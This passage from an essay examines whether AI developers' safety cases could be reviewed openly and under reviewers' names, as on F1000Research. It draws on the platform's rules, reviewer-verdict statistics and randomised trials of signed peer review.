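# Open, signed review of AI developers' safety cases on the F1000Research model

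## Safety cases and the F1000Research review process

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The system's developer writes it, usually before a major decision such as whether to put the system into service. A reviewer checks it before it goes to the decision-makers. Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that following design rules did not make developers think through the safety of the whole system. They are now common in aviation and nuclear power, and academics, governments and AI companies have recently taken an interest in writing them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

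F1000Research is an open-access platform that published its first articles in 2012. It publishes articles before peer review, and invited experts then review them in public under their own names. Each report stays with the version of the article that the expert read. Whether AI safety cases could be reviewed in a similar way depends partly on the mechanics and partly on who the reviewers are, because some of the people who could judge a frontier AI system work for its developer or sell services to that developer.

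### A safety case in miniature

A safety case has four components, according to Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They sketch a case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. Simplified, and with a red line added for illustration, it runs like this:

- Top claim: in this deployment, the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
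- First sub-claim: a model that stays below certain capability "red lines" could not cause such an event even if it tried. The evidence is a record of how the developer consulted experts to set the lines, with their names and conclusions.
- Second sub-claim: this model stays below every line. It cannot, say, guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The evidence is a report on the developer's own tests, including the test scripts, and another from outside testers who tried to draw the capability out.
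- Third sub-claim: the model will still be below the lines after a year of better prompting and better tools. The evidence is a forecast from past trends. Once improvements outrun the forecast, the developer must write a new case.

A reviewer can challenge any of these lines separately, for example by arguing that the outside testers had too little time or that the experts overlooked a route to mass harm. If one sub-claim fails, the top claim loses its support, even if the other evidence is good. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not vouch for a case built this way. The sketch also suits only a fairly weak model. When a model crosses a red line, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards contain the model, or that it will not use the capabilities it has.

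In principle, the developer bears the burden of proof, and the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Critics of safety cases in older industries say they give false assurance, because it is very hard to write a sound one and hard to detect when one is weak. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. If the critics are even partly right, how far a safety case can be trusted depends largely on how well it has been reviewed.

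AI developers do not yet routinely publish full safety cases. The closest documents they regularly publish are risk reports, which assess the risks from their models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has been reviewing these reports since 2025. A risk report resembles a safety case in that the developer reaches a conclusion about risk and cites tests and safeguards in support. It falls short when the developer leaves out the steps connecting that evidence to the conclusion. For example, a developer can describe many tests and call the remaining risk low without stating how much risk would be too much or explaining why the tests are enough to rule it out. Under the definition that Buhl and colleagues use, a safety case must also justify the developer's safety policy, not just show that the developer followed it. The reviewer of a risk report may therefore have to reconstruct the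 argument before judging it.

### One article, from submission to second review

In January 2015 Emily Ford, a librarian at Portland State University, published *Open peer review at four STEM journals* on F1000Research, comparing how the four journals practised it. The article is a convenient example because its whole history is still public, though some of F1000Research's rules have changed since.

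Before a submission goes online, F1000Research's in-house staff check that the authors are active researchers at a recognised institution, that the text is readable and free of plagiarism, that any work on people or animals met the ethical rules, and that the authors have given their methods and released their source data. They do not judge whether the findings are right. F1000 staff estimate that these checks stop 40 to 50 per cent of submissions (Barnett, *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?*, 2025). An article that passes goes online without an editor deciding whether to accept it, within a week of the authors finalising the manuscript. Its title includes the words "Awaiting Peer Review". Ford's article went online on 9 January.

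In Ford's time, authors proposed their own reviewers, subject to staff checks. The Scholarly Kitchen's blog post *PubMed and F1000 Research* (2013) called the potential for bias obvious, but F1000 kept the arrangement for another decade. F1000's editorial team now finds and invites the reviewers, as Nash described on 28 May 2024 in *What is editorial-led peer review and what does it mean for authors?* Authors may still suggest names and may list people they do not want, with reasons. Bias was not the stated motive for the change. Lawrence, writing as F1000's managing director in *Refreshing the F1000 model*, said that finding reviewers had been a chore for authors and had slowed publication. Some of the platform's guidance is out of date: F1000Research's *Open peer review* still tells authors that they must supply at least five names.

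Reviewers must be experts, normally with a doctorate and at least three articles as lead author on a relevant topic. They must also be independent. According to F1000Research's *How It Works*, they must not work at the authors' institute and should not be close collaborators of the authors or have other personal, financial or professional associations with them. A recent joint publication with a lead author counts as a competing interest. Reviewers must declare any remaining interests, and F1000Research publishes the declaration with the report. F1000Research, rather than the authors under review, rewards reviewers with a 20 per cent discount on the fee for publishing an article of their own within the next year.

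The first two reviewer reports on Ford's article appeared on 12 January, three days after the article itself. They came from Scott Walter, a librarian at DePaul University, and Peter Binfield of PeerJ. Ford was comparing four journals, including PeerJ and F1000Research, and F1000Research came out best. Because the platform prints each reviewer's affiliation, any reader could see that someone from PeerJ was judging an account of PeerJ, and could allow for it. Two more reports followed in early March, from Ulrich Pöschl of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry and Pandelis Perakakis of the University of Granada.

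Staff check a report against a code of conduct before they publish it, and it gets its own DOI, a permanent identifier, so that other people can cite it. The reviewer answers a set of questions, among them whether the results adequately support the conclusions, and picks one of three approval statuses. F1000Research's *Guidelines for Article Reviewers* define them roughly as follows:

- Approved: the methods are adequate, the data support the conclusions, and the article needs minor changes or none.
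- Approved with Reservations: the article has academic merit, but the reviewer wants changes, which may be small or may be significant.
- Not Approved: fundamental flaws seriously undermine the findings, and the article needs substantial revision to become valid.

A reviewer may choose the middle status, Approved with Reservations, to ask for a clearer table or for the kind of rewriting that a traditional journal would demand before publication. A reader has to open the report to find out which. Walter chose Approved, while Binfield, Pöschl and Perakakis chose Approved with Reservations.

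Authors can reply publicly beneath each report. Replies are optional, but F1000Research asks authors who revise to send a point-by-point response. Ford answered Walter and Binfield on 4 February, and told Walter that a revision would include the table he had suggested. The second version of the article, published on 20 July, included the table and a short note of the changes at the top. The first version stayed online with its own DOI, as every version does.

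F1000Research then invites all the original reviewers to review the new version, but it cannot require them to. Binfield responded on 29 July and moved to Approved. Perakakis responded on 10 August, wrote that the issues from the first round "were not addressed", and stayed at Approved with Reservations. Walter and Pöschl have no report on the second version.

The official citation of the second version nevertheless reads "2 approved, 2 approved with reservations", although two of those four statuses come from reports on the first version, which Ford had since replaced. The platform intends this. Each report belongs to one version, but a reviewer's latest status carries forward to later versions until the reviewer changes it. Lawrence explained this to the US National Library of Medicine in 2012, in correspondence that Kent Anderson obtained for The Scholarly Kitchen's *Seeking Acceptance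 at F1000 Research* (2013). Anderson objected that an author could win two approvals, rewrite the article, and carry the approvals over to a text that the reviewers had never seen. The page lists every report under the version reviewed, so a careful reader can catch this, but not from the tally alone. The loophole would matter more for a safety case, since a developer may change the model, the safeguards or the terms of access between versions.

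### What it takes to pass

An article passes peer review when it has two Approved statuses, or one Approved and two Approved with Reservations. The rule is current. In April 2026, *How versioning supports transparent research on Gates Open Research* (Nash, 2026) gave the same rule for a sister platform that F1000 runs on the same model.

Once an already published article passes peer review, it is indexed in PubMed, Scopus and other databases where researchers search for literature. F1000Research deposits all the versions and all the reviewers' reports along with it. F1000Research at first counted any two positive statuses as a pass, even two Approved with Reservations. According to F1000's *Points of clarity*, the National Library of Medicine wanted a stricter standard before it would take the articles, and F1000Research then applied that standard across all its indexers.

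Ford's article shows that the standard is still lenient, since an article can pass without any answer to the reviewers' reservations. Pöschl's report of 3 March 2015 brought the count to one Approved and two Approved with Reservations, which is a pass. The revision came more than four months later, and the article had long since passed when Perakakis complained that Ford had not dealt with the reservations.

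Under the current rules, a Not Approved report apparently does not prevent an article from passing peer review. F1000Research's *Open Access Peer Review* requires "at least" the stated number of positive statuses and sets no limit on negative ones, so an article with two Approved and three Not Approved would pass. F1000Research does not spell this out, and the best evidence on practice is old. In 2012 the National Library of Medicine asked what would happen if two rejections followed two approvals, and Lawrence answered that the article would stay indexed unless something like a retraction occurred. In January 2013 The Scholarly Kitchen found an article marked as indexed with one Approved, one Approved with Reservations and one Not Approved. That was probably under the looser early rule, but it shows that a negative report did not prevent indexing at the time.

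A Not Approved report still has some effect. It doesn't count towards the approvals an article needs, so the authors must either persuade the reviewer with a new version or get approvals from other reviewers. The status also appears on the article's page and in its citation. F1000Research says that the status is not a rejection, and the article stays online. According to MNI Open Research's *Publishing Terms & Definitions*, the glossary of another platform that uses F1000's system, nobody can withdraw a published article because of its reviews. The journal eLife has gone further and stopped accepting or rejecting articles after review. It publishes every article it sends to reviewers, together with their public reviews and a short assessment of the strength of the evidence.

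Counting only the positive verdicts is defensible for ordinary research, where two approvals and a dissent often describe a scientific disagreement fairly well. It is much less suitable for a safety case. If the dissenting reviewer has found a way for the model to cause mass harm that the developer missed, approvals from two reviewers who did not notice it should not reassure anyone.

### Open, signed, version-linked, external

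People tend to use "open peer review" as a single term for several separate choices. *What is open peer review?* (Ross-Hellauer, 2017) collected 122 definitions of the term and found 22 combinations of seven traits among them. Four properties matter most for safety cases, and a review can have any one of them without the others.

A review is open when anyone can read the report, even if the referee hasn't signed it. F1000's *What is open peer review?* notes that The EMBO Journal, a molecular biology journal, has published its review files since 2010 but keeps the referees anonymous.

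A review is signed when it carries the names of the people who wrote it. The publisher Frontiers prints reviewers' names with its articles but not their reports, so readers learn who endorsed an article but not what concerns they raised. An organisation's name does not count as a signature. An evaluation company's report may be entirely open, but if it carries only the company's name, no individual has staked their reputation on its verdict, and readers cannot see whether anyone declined to sign it.

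Version-linked review ties each report to the version reviewed and keeps all versions public. PeerJ's *Review History* pages, for example, show the reviews of each draft of an article, but PeerJ names only the reviewers who agree to be named.

An external reviewer is someone not employed by the developer or, in publishing, by the author's institution. When Ford studied PLOS ONE in 2013, it could send articles to outside referees but did not publish their comments, so its review was external but not open. Buhl and colleagues describe safety cases that go to an internal reviewer. If a developer published that reviewer's signed report, tied to a version, the review would have every property except being external.

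F1000Research has all four, and its independence rule is stricter than the fourth. Suppose that an engineer works for a company that a frontier AI developer pays to test its models. The engineer is external, since the developer does not employ them, but has the kind of financial association that F1000Research tells reviewers not to have. The ban on reviewers from the authors' institute would exclude a researcher on the developer's own safety team. A scientific publisher can turn both of them away because there is usually someone else to ask. But *Finding Article Reviewers*, the guidance from NIHR Open Research, which uses the same model, says that in a small field there may be no suitable reviewer who has not worked with the authors, and tells authors in that position to talk to the editors.

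If reviewers of AI safety cases have to come from such a field, disclosing conflicts of interest would have to partly replace F1000Research's practice of excluding reviewers who have them. The outcome would then depend on whether reviewers are willing to sign a public report that finds a developer's safety case unsound when that developer employs them or buys services from their organisation.

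## What F1000Research's published reports and revisions show

F1000Research turns away reviewers with close ties to the authors, so its published reports are only indirect evidence of whether people will sign criticism of a customer or an employer. They are better evidence of how often experts with weak ties, or none, criticise a colleague's work under their own names, which is easier to do, and of whether those experts judge the work more favourably after the author revises it.

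### How often reviewers object

Wellcome Open Research, which F1000 runs for the British research charity Wellcome, published 160 papers and 460 reviewer reports in its first 14 months, from November 2016 to January 2018. Robert Kiley, Wellcome's head of open research, broke the reports down in a post for ASAPbio, a group that promotes open publishing in biology. Of the 385 reports on first versions, 244 were Approved, 132 were Approved with Reservations and nine were Not Approved. Kiley's figure of about 35 per cent for Approved with Reservations is a share of these reports, though he describes it as a share of first-version articles.

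Kiley concluded that reviewers are willing to point out serious problems and sign their criticism. Some clearly are, but nine reports out of 385 is not many, and Approved with Reservations covers trivial requests as well as serious ones. From the statuses alone, we can tell only that between 2 and 37 per cent of these reports identified a serious problem.

Reviewers were somewhat harsher in larger samples. Thelwall, Weigert and colleagues (2019), in *Does the use of open, non-anonymous peer review in scholarly publishing introduce bias?*, counted 5,821 reports on first versions at F1000Research. The newest figures, from Barnett, cover 37,332 reports from F1000Research, Wellcome Open Research, Gates Open Research and Open Research Europe.

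| Reports counted | Number | Approved | Approved with Reservations | Not Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Open Research, first versions, 2016 to 2018 (Kiley) | 385 | 63% | 34% | 2% |
| F1000Research, first versions, 2012 to 2019 (Thelwall and colleagues) | 5,821 | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| Four F1000 platforms, all versions, to May 2025 (Barnett) | 37,332 | 54% | 38% | 8% |

Barnett's count includes second and later versions, which tend to get more favourable verdicts, so the share of Not Approved among first-version reports is probably a little above 8 per cent. The increase doesn't seem to come from weaker screening, because F1000Research's staff have turned away a growing share of submissions. They rejected about 25 per cent in the early years, according to Rebecca Lawrence and Vitek Tracz of F1000, and 36 per cent for most of 2019, according to Thelwall and colleagues. The staff's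 latest estimate is 40 to 50 per cent.

The median report in Barnett's collection is 202 words long, and a quarter of the reports have 67 words or fewer, which is too few to work through even a very small safety case. One report in a small random sample contained the phrase "Certainly! Here are some potential review questions for the manuscript", apparently pasted from a chatbot, along with six references to the reviewer's own work. Signing a report doesn't guarantee that the reviewer read the article closely.

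### Finding reviewers, and waiting for them

Lawrence and Tracz report that F1000Research invited an average of ten reviewers for each article that passed review. For Wellcome Open Research, Kiley put the mean at 11 and the median at nine. These figures exclude articles that never passed, which may have needed more invitations. Wellcome Open Research received an average of about 2.4 reports on the first version of each paper, so perhaps a quarter of the people invited wrote one.

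Lawrence and Tracz had worried that people would be reluctant to sign, but they say recruiting reviewers was no harder than at ordinary journals. The closest benchmark weakly suggests that it was harder. Silverchair, whose ScholarOne system handles submissions for many journals, found that reviewers accepted 43 per cent of invitations in 2018 and 22 per cent in 2024, as summarised in NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). F1000's figure of a quarter, from around 2018, is well below 43 per cent. But ScholarOne's figure includes people who agreed to review and never delivered a report. F1000's platform was also young and had little prestige, which might have put reviewers off as much as having to sign did.

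Some articles never get enough reviewers. Kirkham and Moher's *Who and why do researchers opt to publish…* (2018) covers all 1,865 articles that F1000Research had published by the end of November 2017 and gives their status six months later. Four-fifths were in PubMed, including 51 editorials that did not need review. But 253 articles (14 per cent) had been under review for more than a year, and review of another 36 had stopped.

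More recent counts suggest that the problem persists. *FMMD* (Zhuang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected all 10,914 F1000Research articles up to 1 January 2026 to build a dataset for training AI reviewers. Of these, 5,755 had passed review, 1,227 needed revision, 1,957 had only some of the reviews they needed, and 1,975 had no reports. The last two groups make up 36 per cent of the total, but that overstates the share that are stuck, because it includes articles only days old and probably some editorials. An earlier dataset, *NLPeer* (2022), left out roughly 2,000 F1000Research articles that had no review of their first version, calling them "stale submissions", but some of those must also have been new. Kirkham and Moher's 14 per cent is more reliable, because they checked how long each article had waited.

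An author whose article stalls in review has few options, because submitting to F1000Research commits the author to its review process and rules out sending the article to a journal afterwards. In Kirkham and Moher's survey, a few authors said they felt "trapped". A developer with an unreviewed safety case would be in a much more comfortable position, since its model could already be in service. The words "Awaiting Peer Review" would do the developer little harm unless a regulator, or the developer's own policy, made deployment depend on the reviews.

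Less favourable verdicts also take longer to arrive. Thelwall and colleagues found that reports on an article's first version arrived an average of 24 days after publication when the verdict was Approved, 37 days when it was Approved with Reservations and 49 days when it was Not Approved. They think reviewers are harder to find for complex or controversial articles. Whatever the cause, the first reports are more favourable on average than the full set, so anyone who had to decide on a model's release a month after its safety case was published would get too favourable an impression of the case.

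### What happens after a revision

Authors revise a good deal, often without having to. Among the articles that had passed review by 2018, Kirkham and Moher found that 74 per cent passed on the first version, 23 per cent after one revision and the rest after two or more. Authors can also revise after passing, as Ford did. Zhuang and colleagues found an average of 1.6 versions per article, so at most about 60 per cent of articles were revised. The share is probably nearer half, since some authors revise more than once.

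It is harder to tell what the revisions change, because counts of versions and verdicts do not distinguish a new analysis from a corrected typo. Anyone could compare the versions to find out. Outside F1000Research, *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing, with limited effect on manuscripts' content* (2021) compared preprints with the articles that journals later published, and found what its title states. If revisions at F1000Research are similar, a higher version number on a safety case would be weak evidence that the developer had dealt with the main objection.

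Reviewers who return are usually satisfied. At Wellcome Open Research, 69 of the 75 reports on second versions (92 per cent) were Approved, compared with 63 per cent of reports on first versions. Kiley's figures do not track individual reviewers, so we can't tell how many raised their verdicts, and some of the 69 may have approved the first version too. Reviewers had expressed reservations or withheld approval in 141 first-version reports. With only 75 reports on second versions, at least 66 of those 141 had no follow-up by January 2018. Some authors had not yet revised their papers. In other cases the reviewer may have lost interest or not wanted to repeat an objection in public.

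F1000Research doesn't publish how many reviewers come back to judge a new version, but Barnett's totals of 26,474 reports on first versions and 8,995 on second versions allow a rough estimate. If about half of the first-version reports were on articles that were later revised, reviewers returned about two times in three, or less often if new reviewers wrote some of the later reports. Two of the four reviewers of Ford's article returned. A public review system for safety cases would need a higher rate, because the person who found a flaw is often the best judge of whether the developer has fixed it.

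Barnett also found that a reviewer's verdict on a revised article can depend on whether it cites the reviewer's own work. He compared reviewers of the same version of the same article, so differences in quality between articles could not explain the result. On first versions, being cited made no clear difference. On later versions, reviewers whose work was cited approved about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the others. In a separate analysis of reviewers who had asked for citations to their own work, those who got them approved the second version 92 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for those who did not.

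Authors who add a citation may also be more likely to fix everything else, which could explain part of that last gap. In eLife's published review of the study, a reviewer noted that much of the effect shrinks or disappears depending on how Approved with Reservations is counted. When Barnett counted it as a favourable verdict, the difference on later versions was no longer clear. Still, the study suggests that a citation may sway reviewers even when they sign their reports publicly, and a testing contract is a much larger favour.

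### Leniency and conformity

Thelwall and colleagues used the first-version reports to test for two biases that critics of open review expect. Reviewers might be lenient with authors they are likely to meet, and they might conform to reports already posted. Three of the study's five authors worked for F1000. Thelwall, who worked at the University of Wolverhampton, did the analysis independently.

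To test for leniency, they asked whether reviewers were kinder to authors in their own country, whom they are more likely to know. They scored the first report on each article from 1 for Not Approved to 3 for Approved, then compared same-country reviewers' scores with the rest in each of the 20 countries with the most articles. In most countries, same-country reviewers gave higher scores. They report this result for 16 countries and the reverse for three, but their table shows 14 and four, with equal scores in Thailand and no same-country reviewers in Belgium.

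Most of the gaps were small or rested on few articles. The gap was 0.03 points for American authors and 0.18 for British authors. Only Egypt's was statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. All 15 Egyptian first reviewers of Egyptian articles chose Approved, while reviewers from elsewhere averaged 2.29. Most of these authors and reviewers worked in dentistry. On one article, an Egyptian reviewer chose Approved while a British reviewer made what the team considered a good case for Not Approved. The team suspected that members of a supportive community avoided being too critical of each other or recommended less experienced colleagues as reviewers.

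If nationality made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to four would occur only about 3 per cent of the time, so the pattern is probably real, even though few of the countries provide strong evidence individually. In the version published in 2020, the team called the evidence weak but advised caution about same-country reviewers if other studies confirmed the pattern. It is also unclear whether signing contributed, since an anonymous reviewer who can see the author's name can also favour a compatriot.

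The Egyptian dentists are a more useful comparison for AI safety cases than the averages are, because the people able to judge a frontier AI system are also few. Sharing a country with someone is a weak tie that hardly seems to matter in a large research community, but it may matter a lot in a small one where people expect to keep working together.

F1000Research publishes each report soon after it arrives, so later reviewers can read the earlier ones. The team used this to test whether reviewers conformed. In 143 of 3,237 reports, the reviewer explicitly mentioned a previous reviewer's report. Those reviewers were no more likely than others to give the same verdict as the earlier reports. The team also reasoned that reviewers were more likely to have read a report that had been online longer, so if they conformed, agreement should have risen with the gap between reports. It fell slightly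 instead (a correlation of -0.12), perhaps because difficult articles take longer to review and divide opinion.

Neither test rules out conformity. A reviewer can be swayed by an earlier report without mentioning it, and someone who disagrees with a published report may decide not to submit their own. But strong pressure to conform would probably have left some sign. On this evidence, there is little need to hold back the first reports on a safety case until all the reviewers have finished.

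### Reviewers chosen by authors

Authors suggested their own reviewers for most of the period these figures cover. Kent Anderson attacked this arrangement in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Wellcome Money* (2016), when Wellcome announced its platform. He expected authors to invite friends to give a paper "a quick once-over and thumbs-up". He argued that publishing before review would make this problem worse because a reviewer with doubts would have to undo a publication. He also objected that F1000 was paid only when it published, and that Wellcome funded both the research and the outlet. He asked whether readers would trust a "Pfizer Open Research" run the same way for Pfizer's own scientists.

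A commenter replied that everyone could see these conflicts and allow for them, and that anyone could catch a sloppy review because the reports were online. Anderson answered that disclosing a conflict does not remove it.

F1000 and Wellcome made much the same defence as the commenter. Kiley wrote that authors know best who the experts are. F1000's staff rely on reviewers' own declarations and also search PubMed for recent collaborations with the authors. Beyond that, Kiley expected the system to be "self-policing", since anyone could see who had reviewed what. Lawrence and Tracz admitted that F1000 had feared a bias towards favourable reports, but said the bias "has not materialised". In *author-led peer reviewer selection*, a blog post from around 2018, F1000 added that 71 per cent of the authors it surveyed believed that choosing reviewers let them make sure the reviewers had the right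 experience.

Authors' satisfaction is poor evidence here, since a lenient review is likely to satisfy an author. Lawrence and Tracz also gave no comparison to support their claim that the bias had not appeared. Nine of the 296 authors who answered Kirkham and Moher's survey questioned the quality of the reviews. Their comments included suggestions that reviewers chosen by authors may be biased, or may hold back because their names are public. Kirkham and Moher thought the high pass rate on first versions might support these concerns.

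Self-policing also depends on people reading the reviews. Barnett took a random sample of 200 reviews and found that people viewed each one 1.2 times a year on average. A safety case for a well-known AI model would attract far more attention, at least in its first week. But checking whether a reviewer has been too lenient about a technical argument takes an expert with time to spare, and many of the experts would have ties of their own.

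In 2024 F1000 began choosing reviewers itself instead of leaving the choice to authors, so verdicts from before and after the change can be compared. If authors had been picking lenient reviewers, the share of Approved verdicts should have dropped. Lawrence reported that the new process was faster in tests but did not mention verdicts. The reviewer reports Barnett studied run to May 2025, but he does not separate those from before and after the change. Whether authors picked lenient reviewers may matter less for safety cases, because letting a developer choose its own reviewers would be hard to justify even if F1000's authors had chosen theirs fairly.

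### Why rejections are rare

One explanation for the small share of Not Approved verdicts is that most of the articles are sound. F1000's staff turn away many submissions before review, and Wellcome Open Research publishes only work that Wellcome has funded, so a panel of experts has usually vetted the project already. Another is that reviewers are kind, either because the authors picked them or because they do not want to make enemies in public. A third, which Thelwall and colleagues raise, is that people who think an article is bad may decline to review it because they would rather not say so under their own name.

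All three explanations fit the figures, and all three may be partly true. Distinguishing between them would require a comparison group, such as anonymous reviews of the same articles, and F1000Research has none. Comparing it with journals that use anonymous review would not help much, because they receive different articles and their reviewers also help an editor decide what to publish. A record of who declined to review, and why, would help test the third explanation, though people who decline for fear of offending a colleague are unlikely to say so.

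Selective refusal is the most worrying possibility for safety cases, because readers can dispute a report that seems too kind but can't read the objections of a reviewer who declined. Suppose ten experts receive invitations to review a developer's safety case, and the four with serious doubts decline because they hope to work with the developer again. The published reports could be honest, careful and favourable, and still give a false impression of what the ten experts think. Thelwall and colleagues concluded that measuring the effect of signing properly would take a trial that randomly selects which reviewers have to reveal their names.

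## Trials and surveys of signed review

Medical journals had already run several trials of signed review, most of them at the BMJ. The editors randomly chose which reviewers would be named, then compared the reviews. The trials differed in who saw the reviewer's name: the paper's other reviewer, its authors, or anyone who visited the journal's website. F1000Research publishes both the reviewer's name and the report, so it combines changes that the trials made one at a time.

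### Naming reviewers to the authors

For *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers…* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper the BMJ had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers in five random groups, two of which had to sign their reports. Only 221 reviewers returned a report. The signing groups commented on an average of 1.7 and 1.8 of the weaknesses and the other groups on about two, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the table of trials in Godlee's *Making Reviewers Visible* (2002), signing also had no significant effect on recommendations or refusals. The table gives no results for tone or time spent.

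The most worrying result for safety cases is that the average reviewer missed six of the eight weaknesses, which has little to do with signing. If four reviewers each had an independent one-in-four chance of noticing any given weakness, on average two or three of the eight would still escape all of them. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because they tend to notice the same obvious problems.

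Also in 1998, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans tried showing BMJ reviewers' names to the other reviewer of the same paper, and found no difference in review quality large enough to matter to an editor. In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (1999), van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues sent each of 125 manuscripts to two reviewers and picked one at random to be identified to the manuscript's authors. Two editors and the corresponding author then scored each review from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire, without knowing which reviewer had agreed to be named. The team had decided in advance that a difference below 0.4 points would not matter.

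Editors gave the named reviewers an average score of 3.09 and the anonymous reviewers 3.06. Both groups spent about the same time on their reviews. The trial did not score tone separately, but its questionnaire had an item on how constructive the comments were, and authors' scores on that item did not differ significantly between the groups. Named reviewers recommended publication for 56 per cent of papers and anonymous reviewers for 51 per cent. The difference was not significant, but its confidence interval runs from 9 points lower to 19 points higher, so the trial was too small to rule out named reviewers being considerably more lenient.

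Signing had a clearer effect on who took part. Of the reviewers the BMJ asked to be identified, 35 per cent declined to review, compared with 23 per cent of those who would stay anonymous. The difference was only just statistically significant. Nine of the 44 who declined in the first group said they did so mainly because they opposed open review in principle, which would account for more than half of that group's 15 extra refusals.

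More people declined in one group than in the other, so the reviewers who remained may have differed too. A trial at the British Journal of Psychiatry, published in 2000, largely avoided this problem. The editor wrote to all 322 reviewers on the journal's database, and 245 agreed to let authors see their names. Over the next 18 months, each time one of them took on a paper, the journal chose at random whether the authors would learn the reviewer's name. Everyone in the trial had already agreed to signing, and reviewers returned their reports at almost the same rate whether they had to sign (87 per cent) or not (88 per cent).

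Reviewers recommended rejection 18 per cent of the time when they had to sign and 33 per cent of the time when they did not. The same pool of people wrote both sets of reviews, so most of this difference probably comes from reviewers changing what they wrote. The change was measured among volunteers, who presumably minded signing less than their colleagues did.

Reviewers recommended outright acceptance in 25 per cent of signed reviews and 24 per cent of unsigned ones. Those who signed recommended rejection less often and asked for revision or resubmission more often. In Godlee's table, signed reviews score 3.35 for quality and unsigned reviews 3.14. Signed reviews also took about 24 minutes longer, although only about half of the reviewers recorded their time. They scored higher for discussing a paper's methods and were slightly more courteous (4.51 against 4.27 out of 5). Reviewers who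 signed may have listed much the same faults as those who didn't, but drawn a milder conclusion from them.

On F1000Research, a reviewer who softened a verdict in this way would choose Approved with Reservations instead of Not Approved, which may partly explain why Not Approved is rare there. If reviewers of safety cases do the same, the faults listed in a signed report will be a better guide to what the reviewer thinks than the verdict.

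The psychiatry journal also kept using reviewers who had refused to join the trial. Two trainee editors scored 57 of their reports without knowing who had written them. The average score was 2.78, lower than for either group in the trial. On that measure, a journal that made signing compulsory would lose little if these reviewers left. But the published results leave out their recommendations, so we can't tell whether the people who refused to sign were also the harshest critics.

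### Posting signed reports online

The BMJ made signing its normal practice in 1999, so it could test the effect of publishing reviews separately from the effect of signing them. In a trial by van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), all the reviewers signed, and the manuscripts' authors saw their names. The researchers randomly chose which reviewers to tell, after they had agreed to review, that their report might appear on the BMJ's website.

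The results cover 471 manuscripts with one reviewer each. Editors' scores for the two groups differed by 0.04 points. Reviewers who expected publication took 182 minutes on average, compared with 157 for the others. They recommended acceptance 62 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent, a difference that was not significant. The trial did not measure tone separately. Godlee had argued in 2002 that publication should make reviewers less likely to give a bad article "an easy ride", because their own peers would be reading. The trial does not support that argument, but it also does not show that publication made reviewers more lenient.

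More than half of the people the BMJ approached (568 of 1,039) declined to take part. The refusal rate doesn't measure how many reviewers publication drives away, because people declined before anyone knew which group a paper was in, and the team didn't know how many would have declined anyway. Nobody withdrew after learning that their report might go online, but the invitation had described the study, so people who strongly objected to publication had probably already declined.

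The trial is also limited as a guide to F1000Research's model because the BMJ posted reviews only for papers it accepted. If a reviewer recommended rejection and the editors agreed, the report would not appear online. A public review of a safety case would publish hostile reports too, and none of these trials tested how reviewers behave when they expect such reports to be published.

When a reviewer had recommended rejection, authors rated the review's quality 0.6 points lower than editors did, even though the authors had not been told the recommendation. The 1999 trial had a similar result. Developers would probably also be biased against critical reviewers, which is a good reason not to let developers decide which reviewers to invite back.

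### The trials together

Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, found seven randomised trials of open review. They left the 2010 trial out of their pooled analysis because both of its groups had signed their reviews. Besides the trials above, they included one from India, which named reviewers to each other, and one from Denmark, which named them to authors.

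Signing raised the quality of reviews by 0.14 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. That is well below the 0.4 points that the BMJ's editors thought would matter. Reviewers who signed spent about 11 minutes longer on a review. In their discussion, Bruce and colleagues call this an increase, but their confidence interval includes zero.

The effect on recommendations was larger. Signing reduced the odds that a reviewer recommended rejection by 44 per cent. For example, if anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting 40 per cent of papers, signed reviewers would recommend rejecting about 27 per cent, with an uncertainty range of about 18 to 39 per cent. The trials also differed more than chance alone would easily explain. That signing makes reviewers less likely to recommend rejection is fairly well supported, but the size of the effect could be anything from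 trivial to very large.

The pooled result suggests that named reviewers are more likely to recommend publication, and it is better evidence than the single trial that advocates of F1000Research's model have sometimes relied on. For example, a post published by ORCID, which runs a registry of identifiers for researchers, responds to the worry about soft reviews by citing a BMJ trial in which named reviewers were no more likely to recommend publication.

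The 1999 trial found that reviewers who had to be named were more likely to decline, while the two trials from 1998 found no significant difference. Bruce and colleagues did not pool these results. After signing became routine at the BMJ, only a handful of reviewers a year gave it as their reason for declining, according to *Is open peer review the fairest system?*, a debate article in favour of the practice. This is somewhat reassuring, but reviewers who dislike signing may have stopped reviewing for the BMJ altogether.

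*A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a later trial among AI researchers, held at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Some reviewers could see each other's names while they discussed a paper, and others could not. Reviewers wrote 611 posts in the anonymous discussions and 514 in the named ones. The team also examined politeness, senior reviewers' influence on the final decision, and reviewers' opinions of the experience. Overall, they found small but significant differences in favour of anonymity. The trial did not test signing reviews for authors to read, but it suggests that AI researchers say a little less when their colleagues know who is speaking.

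### When signing is optional

From late 2014 to 2017, five Elsevier journals published the reviewers' reports on every paper they accepted (one had started in 2012). Reviewers could choose whether to sign their reports. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) compared 18,525 reviews from before and during this pilot.

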